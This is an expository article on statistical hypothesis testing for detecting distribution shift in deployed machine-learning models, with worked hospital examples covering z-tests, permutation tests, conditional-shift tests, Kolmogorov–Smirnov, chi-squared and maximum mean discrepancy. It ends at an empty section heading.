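# Hypothesis testing for distribution-shift detection: null hypotheses, Type I error and power in machine learning

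## What does a significance test do when it looks for distribution shift?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in use. For example, a classifier trained on daylight photographs may receive pictures from a night camera, or a credit model trained on one decade's borrowers may have to score the next decade's. To detect shift, an analyst collects data from before and after deployment and runs a hypothesis test, which raises an alarm when the two sets of data differ by more than chance plausibly explains.

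A test is needed because machine-learning systems tend to "fail silently," as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly*, whereas ordinary software often stops or prints an error when it receives the wrong kind of input. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) describe the same pattern in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and practitioner sources. A system can stay online and return well-formed answers while the quality of those answers falls.

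The direct way to tell whether a model's error rate has changed is to compare its predictions with the true outcomes, called labels. Once a model is in use, however, labels often come late or never. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: a bank may learn of a fraud only after an investigation or a chargeback, and a lender learns of a default months after making the loan. Medicine has the same difficulty. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI-based healthcare tools on the US regulator's register had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The model's inputs and outputs are available immediately. A change in them is an imperfect sign that the error rate has changed, but it is often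 the only early sign.

Significance tests are useful for changes too small to distinguish from chance by eye. Larger changes can be obvious without a test. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts from a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 9% of patients a day (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case in each health system, and for 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. The study did not measure whether the model's accuracy had changed.

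### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier to flag cases for urgent review. Before deployment, it flagged 100 of 1,000 cases that were not used in its training, or 10%. In its first week of use, it flags 32 of 200 new cases, or 16%. The increase could reflect a real change in the patients, or it could be due to chance in which 200 people came in.

The 1,000 earlier cases are the *reference sample*, which is held-out data from the *source distribution* (P), the distribution of the training-time data. The 200 new cases come from the *target distribution* (Q), the distribution of the data the model receives in use. The reference cases are held out of training because a model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones, so its outputs on the two could differ even if P and Q were identical.

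A test starts from a *null hypothesis*, the claim that the analyst will try to reject. In shift detection, this is usually the claim that nothing relevant has changed. Rabanser and colleagues write it as p(x) = q(x), meaning that the inputs have the same distribution in source and target. Their *alternative hypothesis* is that the two distributions differ. The example uses a narrower null, that the classifier's flag rate is the same in source and target. A shift can occur in the inputs, the class frequencies or the relation between input and label, and the choice of null determines which of these a test can detect.

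Next comes the *test statistic*, the single number on which the decision rests. For two proportions the usual choice is z, the gap between the rates divided by the gap that chance typically produces. If the null is true, both samples share one flag rate, and the best estimate of it pools them: 132 flags in 1,200 cases, or 11%. The typical chance gap, or standard error, is then

√(0.11 × 0.89 × (1/1000 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.0242,

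and so z = (0.16 − 0.10) / 0.0242 ≈ 2.48.

With samples of this size, z closely follows a normal distribution when the null is true. The probability of a value at least 2.48 from zero in either direction is then about 0.013. This is the *p-value*, the probability of a test statistic at least as extreme as the one observed if the null is true. Because the p-value is calculated assuming no change, it is not the probability that no change has occurred.

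To turn the p-value into a decision, the analyst compares it with the *significance level*, alpha. Alpha is the probability of a false alarm that the analyst is willing to accept, usually 0.05. The analyst rejects the null when the p-value is at or below alpha. Dolin and colleagues state the same rule with a critical value for the statistic. For z at the 0.05 level, the critical value is 1.96, so the example's value of 2.48 raises an alarm.

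### Two errors, and power

The test can raise a false alarm by rejecting a true null hypothesis (a *Type I error*) or miss a shift by failing to reject a false one (a *Type II error*). *Power* is the probability that the test rejects the null under a stated shift and sample size, or one minus the probability of a Type II error.

To calculate power, the analyst has to suppose a particular shift. Let the true flag rates be 10% in the source and 16% in the target, and keep the samples at 1,000 and 200. The test raises an alarm when the observed gap exceeds about 1.96 × 0.0242, or 0.0475. From one pair of samples to the next, the observed gap varies around its true value of 0.06 with a standard error of

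√(0.10 × 0.90/1000 + 0.16 × 0.84/200) ≈ 0.0276.

The alarm threshold is therefore 0.45 standard errors below the centre, and about 67.5% of the normal curve lies above it. In roughly one week out of three, the test would miss a shift that raises the flag rate by more than half.

With 50 new cases, the threshold rises to 0.086, which is above the true gap, so the test raises an alarm only if the sample happens to exaggerate the shift. Power falls to about 31%.

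| True flag rates (source, target) | New cases | Probability of an alarm | Probability of no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10% | 200 | about 5% (Type I error) | about 95% |
| 10%, 16% | 200 | about 67.5% (power) | about 32.5% (Type II error) |
| 10%, 16% | 50 | about 31% (power) | about 69% (Type II error) |

If the classifier flagged 8 of those 50 cases, the observed rate would still be 16%, but z would be only 1.36 and the p-value about 0.17. Dolin and colleagues label this outcome "Accept H0". Most statisticians prefer "fail to reject" because a non-significant result is weak evidence of no shift when the test misses the shift more than two times in three, as in the last row of the table.

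For complicated data there may be no such formula, so researchers estimate both error rates by simulation. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) did this with 130,486 photographs of the retina in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They repeatedly drew one sample from a source set and another from a deliberately shifted target set, ran the test on each pair, and used the share of tests that raised an alarm as their estimate of power. To estimate the Type I error rate, they drew both samples from the source set, so every alarm was false.

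### The same example as a permutation test

The z calculation relies on the normal curve, which suits a comparison of two rates in large samples. For images or a model's scores, the statistic's distribution may be unknown. A *permutation test* avoids this problem by generating the comparison values from the data. In the example, it works as follows.

1. Pool the 1,200 cases and record for each whether the classifier flagged it.
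2. Compute the statistic with the true labels "reference" and "new". Here it is the absolute gap between the two flag rates, 0.06.
3. Shuffle the labels at random, so that some other 200 cases now carry the label "new", and compute the gap again.
4. Repeat step 3 until there are B shuffles, and count the number b that give a gap at least as large as the real one.

The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B).

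On average, a shuffle puts 22 of the 132 flagged cases into the "new" group. The gap reaches 0.06 in either direction only when that group gets at least 32 flagged cases or at most 12. There are too many ways to choose 200 cases out of 1,200 to list them all (the number has over 230 digits), but for yes-or-no data one can calculate exactly what share of them give a gap that large, and it is about 0.018. With 9,999 random shuffles, b would be near 181 and the p-value near (1 + 181)/10,000, which is also about 0.018. This is slightly above the 0.013 from the normal curve because flags come in whole numbers and the curve smooths over the steps. The test rejects at the 0.05 level with either p-value.

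Shuffling labels gives a valid p-value because of a property called *exchangeability*. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call a sequence of observations exchangeable if its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. The cards in a hand from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent, since an ace in the first place makes an ace in the second less likely.

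Suppose the cases are independent and the null is true, so the flag rate is the same on both sides. The 1,200 flags are then exchangeable, and the real labelling is statistically no different from a random one. With B = 19 shuffles, there are 20 values of the statistic including the real one, and each is equally likely to be the largest. The real value is therefore strictly the largest with probability at most 1/20. Only then is b = 0 and the p-value 1/20, or 0.05, so a false alarm at the 0.05 level has probability at most 0.05. The same argument works for any B and any alpha. A p-value at or below alpha requires the real statistic to rank within the top alpha share of the 1 + B values, which happens under the null with probability at most alpha. Ties can only make false alarms rarer.

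The argument does not require normally distributed data or limit the number of dimensions. It holds for samples of any size and for any statistic the analyst chooses before looking at the data. For a model's numerical scores, the statistic could be the difference in means or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical gap between the two samples' cumulative distribution curves. Angelopoulos and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Fisher's randomised experiments and credit E. J. G. Pitman with formalising it in 1937 as a test for arbitrary distributions. Meyer Dwass developed the version with random shuffles in 1957. The argument does require exchangeability under the null, which can fail if, for example, ten scans of one patient are treated as independent cases.

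The guarantee depends on the 1s in the formula, which count the real labelling as one of the possible labellings. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014), which supplies the conditions and proofs for the formula, notes that adding the unshuffled order to the shuffles and taking the plain fraction gives the same number. Many analysts have used b/B instead because it is an unbiased estimate of the true p-value. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false alarms. With 20 random draws under the null and an alpha of 0.05, b/B leads to a false alarm with probability 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly twice the stated rate. More draws shrink the error, but it stays serious when there are many tests. In the paper's example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 permutations each, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if no gene differed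 between the groups, and no correction for the number of tests could remove them.

### What the analyst fixes, and what depends on the shift

Alpha and power are both probabilities of an alarm, but the analyst controls them differently. The analyst chooses alpha before running the test, and if the test's assumptions hold, the false-alarm rate stays at or below alpha whatever the data look like. This is possible because the null hypothesis describes one situation, in which the source and target share a distribution. The alternative covers every way the two distributions can differ, from a flag rate of 10.1% to a target population with nothing in common with the source. Power depends on the particular shift and the sample size, so a claim that a test "has 80% power" is meaningful only if it specifies both.

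Power also depends on the test statistic. A permutation test could use an irrelevant one, such as the difference in the average last digit of the case numbers. Shuffling would still keep its false-alarm rate at or below 5%, but its power to detect a rise in the flag rate would also be at most 5%, because the last digits are unrelated to the flags. To have more power than that, a test needs a statistic that responds to the kind of shift that occurred.

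Lowering alpha reduces false alarms but also makes real shifts harder to detect. If the hospital lowered alpha from 0.05 to 0.01, the p-value of 0.013 would no longer trigger an alarm, and power against the shift from 10% to 16% would drop from 67.5% to about 46%. A strict alpha is still appealing to anyone who tests often, since a weekly test at 0.05 would produce two or three false alarms a year even with no shift.

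### A batch and a single input

A two-sample test assesses a batch as a whole. In the example, it supports the conclusion that the flag rate has changed, but it does not identify any of the 200 cases as anomalous. Being flagged does not make a case unusual, since the classifier also flagged 100 reference cases.

The permutation argument also works for a sample of one. To test whether a single new observation is an outlier, Angelopoulos and colleagues rank it among the others, and the p-value is the share of all observations, including the new one, that are at least as large as it. A flagged new case ties with 100 flagged cases in the reference sample, so its p-value is 101/1001, or about 0.10. None of the 32 flagged cases would count as an outlier at the 0.05 level, although the batch as a whole has a p-value of 0.018.

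Koch and colleagues focused on this kind of shift. Their source data contained retinal photographs of adequate, good and excellent quality, and the target data only adequate ones. Each target image had plenty of counterparts in the source, so an outlier detector had no outliers to find. A batch test that trains a second classifier to tell source images from target images detected the shift in 14% of repetitions with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and all of them with 500.

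A significance test can also miss an input that matters. One corrupted scan among 200 cases can change the flag rate by at most half a percentage point, too little for any two-sample test on that rate to detect, yet it may be the one input on which the model should not act. Rabanser and colleagues note that with only one example from the target distribution, shift detection reduces to anomaly detection, a separate problem with its own methods.

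Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried both approaches on aerial photographs, with a classifier whose accuracy fell from 98.2% on source images to 84.4% on target images from another collection. Their batch tests compared windows of 16, 32 or 64 images with a reference set. Detection generally improved as the windows grew, although one test was already reliable at 16. The methods that score one image at a time separated source from target only moderately. The best of the six would rank a random target image as more unusual than a random source image 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, these methods produce a result within milliseconds of each image's arrival, while a batch test needs a full window, which may take too long to collect on a drone in fast flight.

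## Which claim of "no shift" is being tested?

The hospital's test compared only the share of cases that the classifier flagged. The analyst could instead have tested whether the patients' records, the frequency of urgent cases, or the link between records and urgency had stayed the same. These are separate claims, and a change can make one false while the others remain true.

Write x for an input and y for its label. The joint distribution p(x, y) gives the probability of each input together with each label, and it factorises in two ways:

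p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y ∣ x) = p(y) · p(x ∣ y).

p(y ∣ x) is the probability of label y among cases with input x, and p(x ∣ y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with label y. q denotes the same quantities in the target. *Covariate shift* is a change in p(x) while p(y ∣ x) stays fixed, as when more older patients arrive but a patient of a given age and condition is as likely as before to need urgent care. *Label shift* is a change in p(y) while p(x ∣ y) stays fixed, as when an illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. *Concept shift* is a change in p(y ∣ x), so the best prediction for the same input can change.

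These categories overlap because the two factorisations describe the same joint distribution. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a cough, as do 20% of patients without flu, and that the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%. This is a pure label shift, because p(y) changes and p(x ∣ y) does not. Yet the share of patients who cough rises from 26% to 38%, and the probability that a coughing patient has flu rises from 31% to 63%, so p(x) and p(y ∣ x) change too.

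The meaning of "concept shift" also varies. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses the term for a change in p(x ∣ y) in problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. One of its examples is a new variant of Covid-19 with different symptoms.

The distinctions matter because each kind of shift needs a different correction. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) explains that an analyst can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to the training cases that resemble the target data. For label shift, the analyst can use Bayes' theorem to adjust the model's predicted probabilities to the new class frequencies.

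### A change that the inputs do not reveal

Suppose a laboratory codes a test result as 0 or 1, and half of the patients get each result. In the source data, 90% of patients with a 1 need urgent care, and 10% of patients with a 0 do. Then a software update swaps the two codes.

| Test result x | Label y | Source p(x, y) | Target q(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not urgent | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 0 | urgent | 0.05 | 0.45 |
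| 1 | not urgent | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 1 | urgent | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Suppose a lab result is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 90% of patients with a 1 need urgent care, compared with 10% of patients with a 0. If those two rates swap, p(x) and p(y) stay the same, because each result still has probability 0.5 and half of the patients still need urgent care. But the accuracy of a classifier that flags every 1 falls from 90% to 10%, even though it still flags half of the patients. A test on the inputs, the classifier's outputs or the labels alone raises an alarm with probability at most alpha, however many cases it uses, because its null hypothesis is true. Only a test that uses inputs and labels together can detect the swap.

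Maia Polo and colleagues measure how much of a shift falls in each factor. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the target distribution, which is zero only when the two distributions are equal. It splits in the same two ways as the joint distribution:

KL(x, y) = KL(x) + KL(y ∣ x) = KL(y) + KL(x ∣ y).

For the swapped codes, the joint divergence is 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, all of it in p(y ∣ x) because the inputs contribute nothing. In the flu example, the joint divergence is about 0.154, of which 0.035 comes from the inputs. A test on coughs alone therefore has access to less than a quarter of the total divergence.

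### Seven null hypotheses

In the table below, f(x) is the model's output for input x, and Z₁, …, Zₙ are observations in order of arrival.

| What stays the same | Null hypothesis | Target data needed | What a rejection supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | p(x) = q(x) | Inputs | The inputs have changed | Whether the labels or the model's errors have changed |
| Model outputs | p(f(x)) = q(f(x)) | Inputs | The inputs have changed in a way that alters the outputs | Whether the outputs are less accurate |
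| Class frequencies | p(y) = q(y) | Labels | Some classes are more or less common | Whether cases within a class have changed |
| Inputs within each class | p(x ∣ y) = q(x ∣ y) | Inputs and labels | Cases of at least one class have changed | Whether class frequencies have changed |
| Labels given inputs | p(y ∣ x) = q(y ∣ x) | Inputs and labels | The same input has new label probabilities | Whether label shift is the cause |
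| Joint distribution | p(x, y) = q(x, y) | Inputs and labels | Something has changed | Which factor has changed |
| Order of a stream | Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable | The stream in order, with or without labels | The order carries information | Whether the cause is a shift or dependence between cases |

Some of these nulls imply others. If the joint distribution is unchanged, so is the input distribution, and if the input distribution is unchanged, so is the output distribution of a fixed model. Rejecting the null for the outputs is therefore evidence that the input and joint distributions changed too. An unchanged output distribution does not imply an unchanged input distribution, because a model can give the same outputs for very different inputs. If the analyst also assumes label shift, a change in the outputs can serve as evidence about the class frequencies, which is the idea behind black-box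 shift detection.

The exchangeability null can be false even when nothing differs between "before" and "after". Vovk's example is a program that reads a handwritten letter character by character. In English, "u" nearly always follows "q", so the characters are not exchangeable even if the handwriting never changes. The instances of each character, such as "a", may still be exchangeable among themselves, a weaker property that Vovk calls label-conditional exchangeability. It suits an analyst who wants to detect changes in the handwriting but not in the text.

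None of the seven nulls is about the model's error rate. The claim that the error rate has not risen by more than a given tolerance is a separate null and needs its own test.

Running several of these tests on the same data can narrow down the kind of shift. Maia Polo and colleagues created pure label shift in two image collections and a set of product reviews by giving source and target different proportions of each class. Unless the change in proportions was small, their tests rejected every equality except p(x ∣ y) = q(x ∣ y), as expected from the flu example.

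In another experiment, the source was one collection of handwritten digits (MNIST), and up to 50% of the target came from another (USPS). The tests detected a change in the inputs but none in p(y) or p(y ∣ x). Failing to detect a change in p(y ∣ x) is only weak evidence that it stayed the same, since each test set had only about 310 images. A classifier corrected for covariate shift made better predictions on the mixed data, which is stronger evidence that the shift was mainly in the inputs.

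### Tests of the conditional nulls

The permutation test from the hospital example works directly for testing whether source and target have the same distribution of inputs or outputs, the same class frequencies, or the same joint distribution. It does not work for p(y ∣ x) = q(y ∣ x), because that null allows the input distributions to differ. If they do, source and target cases are not exchangeable even when the null is true, and shuffling the source and target labels could lead the test to reject only because the inputs differ.

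DetectShift, the framework of Maia Polo and colleagues, handles the nulls in a common way. It pools source and target cases and trains a classifier on part of the pool to tell them apart. The classifier's odds give an estimate of the ratio q/p, and the average log ratio over held-out target cases estimates the KL divergence. For a conditional null, the statistic is a difference, such as KL(x, y) − KL(x) for p(y ∣ x). The method of generating comparison values depends on the null:

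- For the unconditional nulls, DetectShift shuffles source and target labels across all held-out cases.
- For p(x ∣ y), it shuffles them only within each class. With a finite set of classes, this keeps the false-alarm rate at or below alpha.
- For p(y ∣ x), it estimates the distribution of labels given inputs and replaces the target cases' real labels with random draws from that estimate.

The guarantee for p(y ∣ x) is only approximate. The false-alarm probability is at most alpha plus the expected total variation distance between the estimated and true label distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. It is measured over all the drawn labels together, so small errors per case accumulate as the test set grows.

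Maia Polo and colleagues also applied DetectShift to monthly credit data from Brazil, where the label was whether a consumer would fall 30 days behind on a debt within the next three months. The total shift grew from August 2019 onward. From February 2020, when the labels began to cover the pandemic, a larger share of the shift came from p(y) and p(y ∣ x). The researchers speculate that relief measures by banks may have caused this.

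Hu and Lei (2020), in *A Distribution-Free Test of Covariate Shift Using Conformal Prediction*, take covariate shift as the null hypothesis. An alarm therefore indicates that the shift is more than a covariate shift. The test needs labelled cases from both distributions.

1. On part of the data, train one classifier to separate source from target by the inputs alone, and another to separate them by inputs and labels together. From their odds, estimate the weight q(x)/p(x) and the score p(y ∣ x)/q(y ∣ x). A low score marks a label that is more typical of the target.
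2. Take one held-out target case and a fresh batch of source cases, and rank the target case's score within the batch. Each case counts in proportion to its weight. If patients over 80 are three times as common in the target as in the source, a source patient over 80 counts three times as much as one from an age group that is equally common on both sides. The weighted rank, with ties broken at random, is a conformal p-value.
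3. Repeat this for K target cases, each with its own batch, and average the p-values. If p(y ∣ x) is unchanged, each p-value is uniform between 0 and 1, so the average should be near 1/2. The test statistic is T = √(12K) × (1/2 − average).

With K = 100 and an average of 0.44, T is about 2.08. This exceeds 1.645, the one-sided critical value at the 0.05 level, so the test rejects.

The weights correct for the difference in inputs, so the false-alarm rate depends on their accuracy. In Hu and Lei's simulations, the rate stayed near 5% with the true weights or good estimates. With random forests, which estimated the weights poorly, the test exceeded its stated rate in all four simulated models.

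*Density Ratio Permutation Tests* (Bordino and Berrett, 2025) uses the weights when shuffling the data. The null is that q is proportional to r × p, for a ratio r that the analyst specifies in advance. A constant r gives the ordinary two-sample null, and an r that depends only on x gives covariate shift. The test gives higher probability to reshufflings that place cases with a high r in the target group. If r is known, this restores exchangeability and controls false alarms at any sample size. If the analyst estimates r, the false-alarm rate can rise with the estimation error.

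Vovk's method computes two p-values for each new observation in a stream of labelled data. The first compares the observation's score only with those of earlier cases of the same class, and the second uses a score that depends only on the class. Non-uniform values of the first indicate a change in p(x ∣ y), and non-uniform values of the second indicate a change in the labels. The method builds a test martingale from each sequence of p-values, which is a running score of evidence that starts at one and is not expected to grow while the null is true. If the stream is exchangeable, the two sequences are independent, so the product of the two martingales is also a valid test martingale. The evidence against exchangeability therefore factors exactly into one part for each kind of shift.

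On 9,298 handwritten digits from the USPS collection, an existing martingale for testing exchangeability in general ended above 10¹⁸. Vovk's within-class martingale reached about 10¹⁰, and his label martingale ended higher than the general one. How the evidence divides between label shift and within-class shift depends on the scores. When Vovk switched to a score based only on the distance to the nearest digit of the same class, the within-class evidence became much stronger and the evidence for label shift weaker. The ratio of the label and within-class martingales therefore does not give the relative sizes of the two shifts, because each measures the evidence found with a particular choice of scores.

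### Why p(y ∣ x) is hard to test

When the inputs are continuous, these methods all rely on an estimate or an assumption, and no test design can avoid this. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved the underlying result for conditional independence, the claim that two variables are unrelated once a third is known. If a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below alpha for every continuous distribution that satisfies this null, its power is at most alpha against every alternative, at any sample size.

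The result applies to shift because "p(y ∣ x) is unchanged" is a claim of conditional independence. Let s record whether a case comes from source or target. Then p(y ∣ x) = q(y ∣ x) exactly when y is independent of s given x. Shah and Peters noted that their result therefore applies to comparing two conditional distributions. Their proof treats each case's group as random, but an analyst usually fixes the two sample sizes. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) proved the same result for fixed sizes in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*.

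The proof encodes one variable in the far decimal places of another. Suppose the input is a blood measurement, and high values mean urgent care in the source but not in the target. If we then make the tenth decimal place of every measurement odd for urgent cases and even for the rest, the label becomes a fixed function of the input, the same in source and target. The null is therefore exactly true, even though no measurement has moved by more than a billionth.

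A test that usually raises an alarm on the original data would usually raise a false one on the edited data. To keep its false-alarm rate at alpha on the edited data, it must give up its power on the original data. A test could in principle look for this particular edit in the tenth decimal, so Shah and Peters considered a large number of possible edits and showed that every test fails on at least one of them.

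The difficulty arises when inputs never repeat exactly. If x takes only a few values, an analyst can compare source and target labels at each value, as in the example of the swapped codes. Angelopoulos and colleagues state the hardness result for any conditioning variable in which no value has positive probability. The result does not apply to the ordinary two-sample nulls, because a permutation test controls false alarms for them under every distribution and still has power against many shifts.

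### Assumptions that restore power

To gain power, the analyst has to rule out some distributions under which the null is true, such as those with a label hidden in the tenth decimal. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) lists the usual restrictions: a known parametric model, a known or accurately estimated conditional distribution, a shape constraint, or smoothness. The weights in Hu and Lei's test are an example of an estimated conditional distribution, because q(x)/p(x) determines how likely a case with input x is to come from the target.

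Smoothness means that nearby inputs have nearly the same label probabilities. The analyst can therefore group cases with similar inputs into bins and shuffle source and target labels only within each bin. Smaller bins make the label probabilities within each bin more nearly equal but leave fewer cases to compare. Chen and colleagues choose the bins based on the sampled inputs and show that even bins of two cases lose at most a constant factor of power when the distributions are smooth.

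Shah and Peters proposed a test that replaces these conditions with a requirement on prediction accuracy. For distribution shift, it would predict both the label y and the group s from x, then multiply the two prediction errors for each case. If p(y ∣ x) is unchanged, the products average out to zero. The false-alarm rate approaches alpha as the sample grows if the product of the two mean squared estimation errors shrinks faster than 1/n and some milder conditions hold.

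However, the test detects only shifts that leave a non-zero average. With equal samples from the two sides of the swapped-code example, the average product is +0.2 for patients with result 0, who are now more often urgent, and −0.2 for patients with result 1. These averages cancel, so the test would raise an alarm about as often as if nothing had changed, even though the classifier's accuracy has fallen from 90% to 10%.

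Simulations by Lee and colleagues show how a test can lose power when an assumption fails. The simulations shifted the outcomes by half a unit, with ten inputs and a sample size of 2,000. A kernel-based test that reweights cases by an estimated density ratio detected the change in 98.4% of runs when the true ratio was bounded, but in 1.2% when it was unbounded, so that some inputs were vastly more common on one side than on the other.

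False alarms can rise too. One conditional independence test, applied directly to samples of fixed size, rejected a true null in 50% of runs at a nominal 5% level. After Lee and colleagues randomly discarded a few cases to restore random group sizes, the rate was 4.8%. In data on superconducting materials with 81 input features, several tests exceeded their stated false-alarm rate when a linear model estimated the density ratio. A more flexible model lowered their rates considerably, but with samples of 2,000, computing took 13 to about 217 times as long, depending on the test.

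## How is a test built for images, text and other high-dimensional data?

A permutation test controls false alarms for any statistic, so the hard part with high-dimensional data is choosing a statistic that changes when the data shift. A colour photograph of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Even if each number could only be "high" or "low", there would be 2³⁰⁷² possible images, and two samples from the same source would almost never share one, so counting how often each image occurs is useless. Practical tests examine one dimension at a time, measure how similar the inputs are to one another, or train a model to find the difference between the samples.

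### One test per dimension

For a single continuous measurement, Rabanser and colleagues use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) is the share of source values at or below z, and F_q(z) is the same share for the target. Suppose the source values are 1, 2, 4 and 7, and the target values are 3, 6, 8 and 9. Half of the source values and none of the target values are at or below 2, which gives a gap of 0.5. No other z gives a larger one, so Z = 0.5.

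The KS statistic depends only on the order of the values, so its null distribution is the same for every continuous measurement and the analyst doesn't need to shuffle the data. In large samples of sizes m and n, the critical value at the 0.05 level is about 1.358 × √((m + n)/(mn)). For the hospital's 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones, this is 0.105. Most of the computation is sorting the values, which is fast even for millions of cases. The test can detect a change in the average, spread or shape of the measurement, but it is less sensitive to changes far out in the tails.

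Testing each of K dimensions separately gives K p-values. Comparing each with 0.05 would cause too many false alarms. With 32 independent dimensions and no shift, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about 81% of the time. The *Bonferroni correction* instead compares the smallest p-value with α/K. Under the null, each p-value falls below α/K with probability at most α/K, so the probability that at least one does is at most K × α/K = α, regardless of how the dimensions depend on one another.

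The correction slowly raises the KS gap needed for an alarm as the number of dimensions grows. In the hospital's case, the required gap rises from 0.105 for one dimension to about 0.147 for 32 dimensions and 0.19 for all 3,072 numbers in a small photograph. The test can still detect a large shift in one dimension, but it may miss a slight change in every dimension because it uses only the largest gap and does not combine evidence across dimensions.

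Bonferroni is also stricter than necessary when the dimensions are related. In *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021) give the example of a classifier with two classes, whose two predicted probabilities always sum to one. The two KS tests are then equivalent, so the correction holds the false-alarm rate to α/2 instead of α, which reduces power. To set the threshold from the data instead, Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt split the source data at random 100 times, ran the whole procedure on each split, and took the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values as the new significance level. Another solution is to use the smallest p-value as the statistic in a permutation test that shuffles whole inputs, which preserves the relations between dimensions.

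Testing each dimension separately cannot reliably detect a shift that is only in how the dimensions depend on each other, whatever multiple-testing correction is used. Suppose two measurements are each 0 for half of the patients and 1 for the other half, and they always agree in the source but never in the target. Each measurement has the same distribution in both, so every one-dimensional null hypothesis is true, and the combined test raises an alarm with probability at most alpha at any sample size. A test on the sum of the two measurements would detect the shift, since the sum is 0 or 2 in the source and always 1 in the target. The choice of dimensions therefore matters. Rabanser and colleagues ran KS tests on several compressed versions of their images as well as on the raw pixels.

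### Counts of predicted classes

If a classifier has already assigned each input to one of C classes, the analyst can compare the class counts with Pearson's chi-squared test. The counts form a table with one row for the source, one for the target and a column for each class. If the null is true, the expected count in a cell is E = (row total × column total)/(all cases), and the statistic is

X² = Σ (O − E)²/E,

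where O is the observed count and the sum runs over all 2C cells. Under the null, X² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose that the hospital's classifier sorts cases into "urgent", "soon" and "routine". The expected counts are in brackets.

| | Urgent | Soon | Routine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cases | 100 (110) | 300 (300) | 600 (590) | 1,000 |
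| New cases | 32 (22) | 60 (60) | 108 (118) | 200 |

The six terms sum to about 6.47, which exceeds the critical value of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom, so the test raises an alarm, with a p-value of 0.039. If the analyst had merged "soon" and "routine", X² would have been 6.13, the square of the z-value of 2.48 in the original example, with a p-value of 0.013. Keeping the two classes separate adds only about 0.34 to X² but raises the critical value from 3.84 to 5.99, because the test then covers more kinds of change.

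The calculation needs only one pass through the data. The chi-squared approximation is poor when expected counts are small (a common rule is at least five per cell), and a permutation test avoids the approximation. The test can detect a change in how often the classifier predicts each class, but not changes within a class, such as the classifier making the same predictions with less confidence.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

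Comparing averages can miss a shift, because two distributions can have equal averages and still differ. Comparing the averages of the squares as well would reveal a change in spread, and comparing the averages of products would reveal a change in how two dimensions depend on each other. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) extends this idea to a very long, even infinite, list of features. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines it as the largest difference between the two distributions in the average value of any one function from a chosen class.

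The class comes from a *kernel*, a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. A kernel corresponds to a list of features φ(x) such that k(x, x′) is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x′), the sum of the products of their matching entries. The average of φ(x) over a distribution is its *mean embedding*, and MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of source and target. Expanding the square of this distance leaves only similarities, so nobody has to compute the features:

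MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the source, y and y′ are independent draws from the target, and E denotes an average. If the distributions are equal, a source input and a target input are on average as similar as two source inputs or two target inputs, so MMD is zero.

With some kernels, MMD can also be zero when the distributions differ. Gretton and colleagues mention a polynomial kernel of degree two, which cannot separate distributions that have the same mean and variance but differently heavy tails. Kernels for which MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal are called *characteristic*. One example is the Gaussian kernel, which Rabanser and colleagues write as

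k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

where ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared differences over all dimensions. The similarity is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate that depends on the bandwidth σ. The usual choice is the *median heuristic*, which *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes as the median of all pairwise distances among the observations.

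For samples x₁, …, x_m and y₁, …, y_n, the unbiased estimator of MMD² is

1/(m(m−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) + 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ_{i≠j} k(y_i, y_j) − 2/(mn) · Σ_{i,j} k(x_i, y_j).

The first two sums leave out each input's similarity to itself, because including it would make the samples look more different than they are. The estimate can therefore be negative, although MMD² cannot.

### MMD by hand

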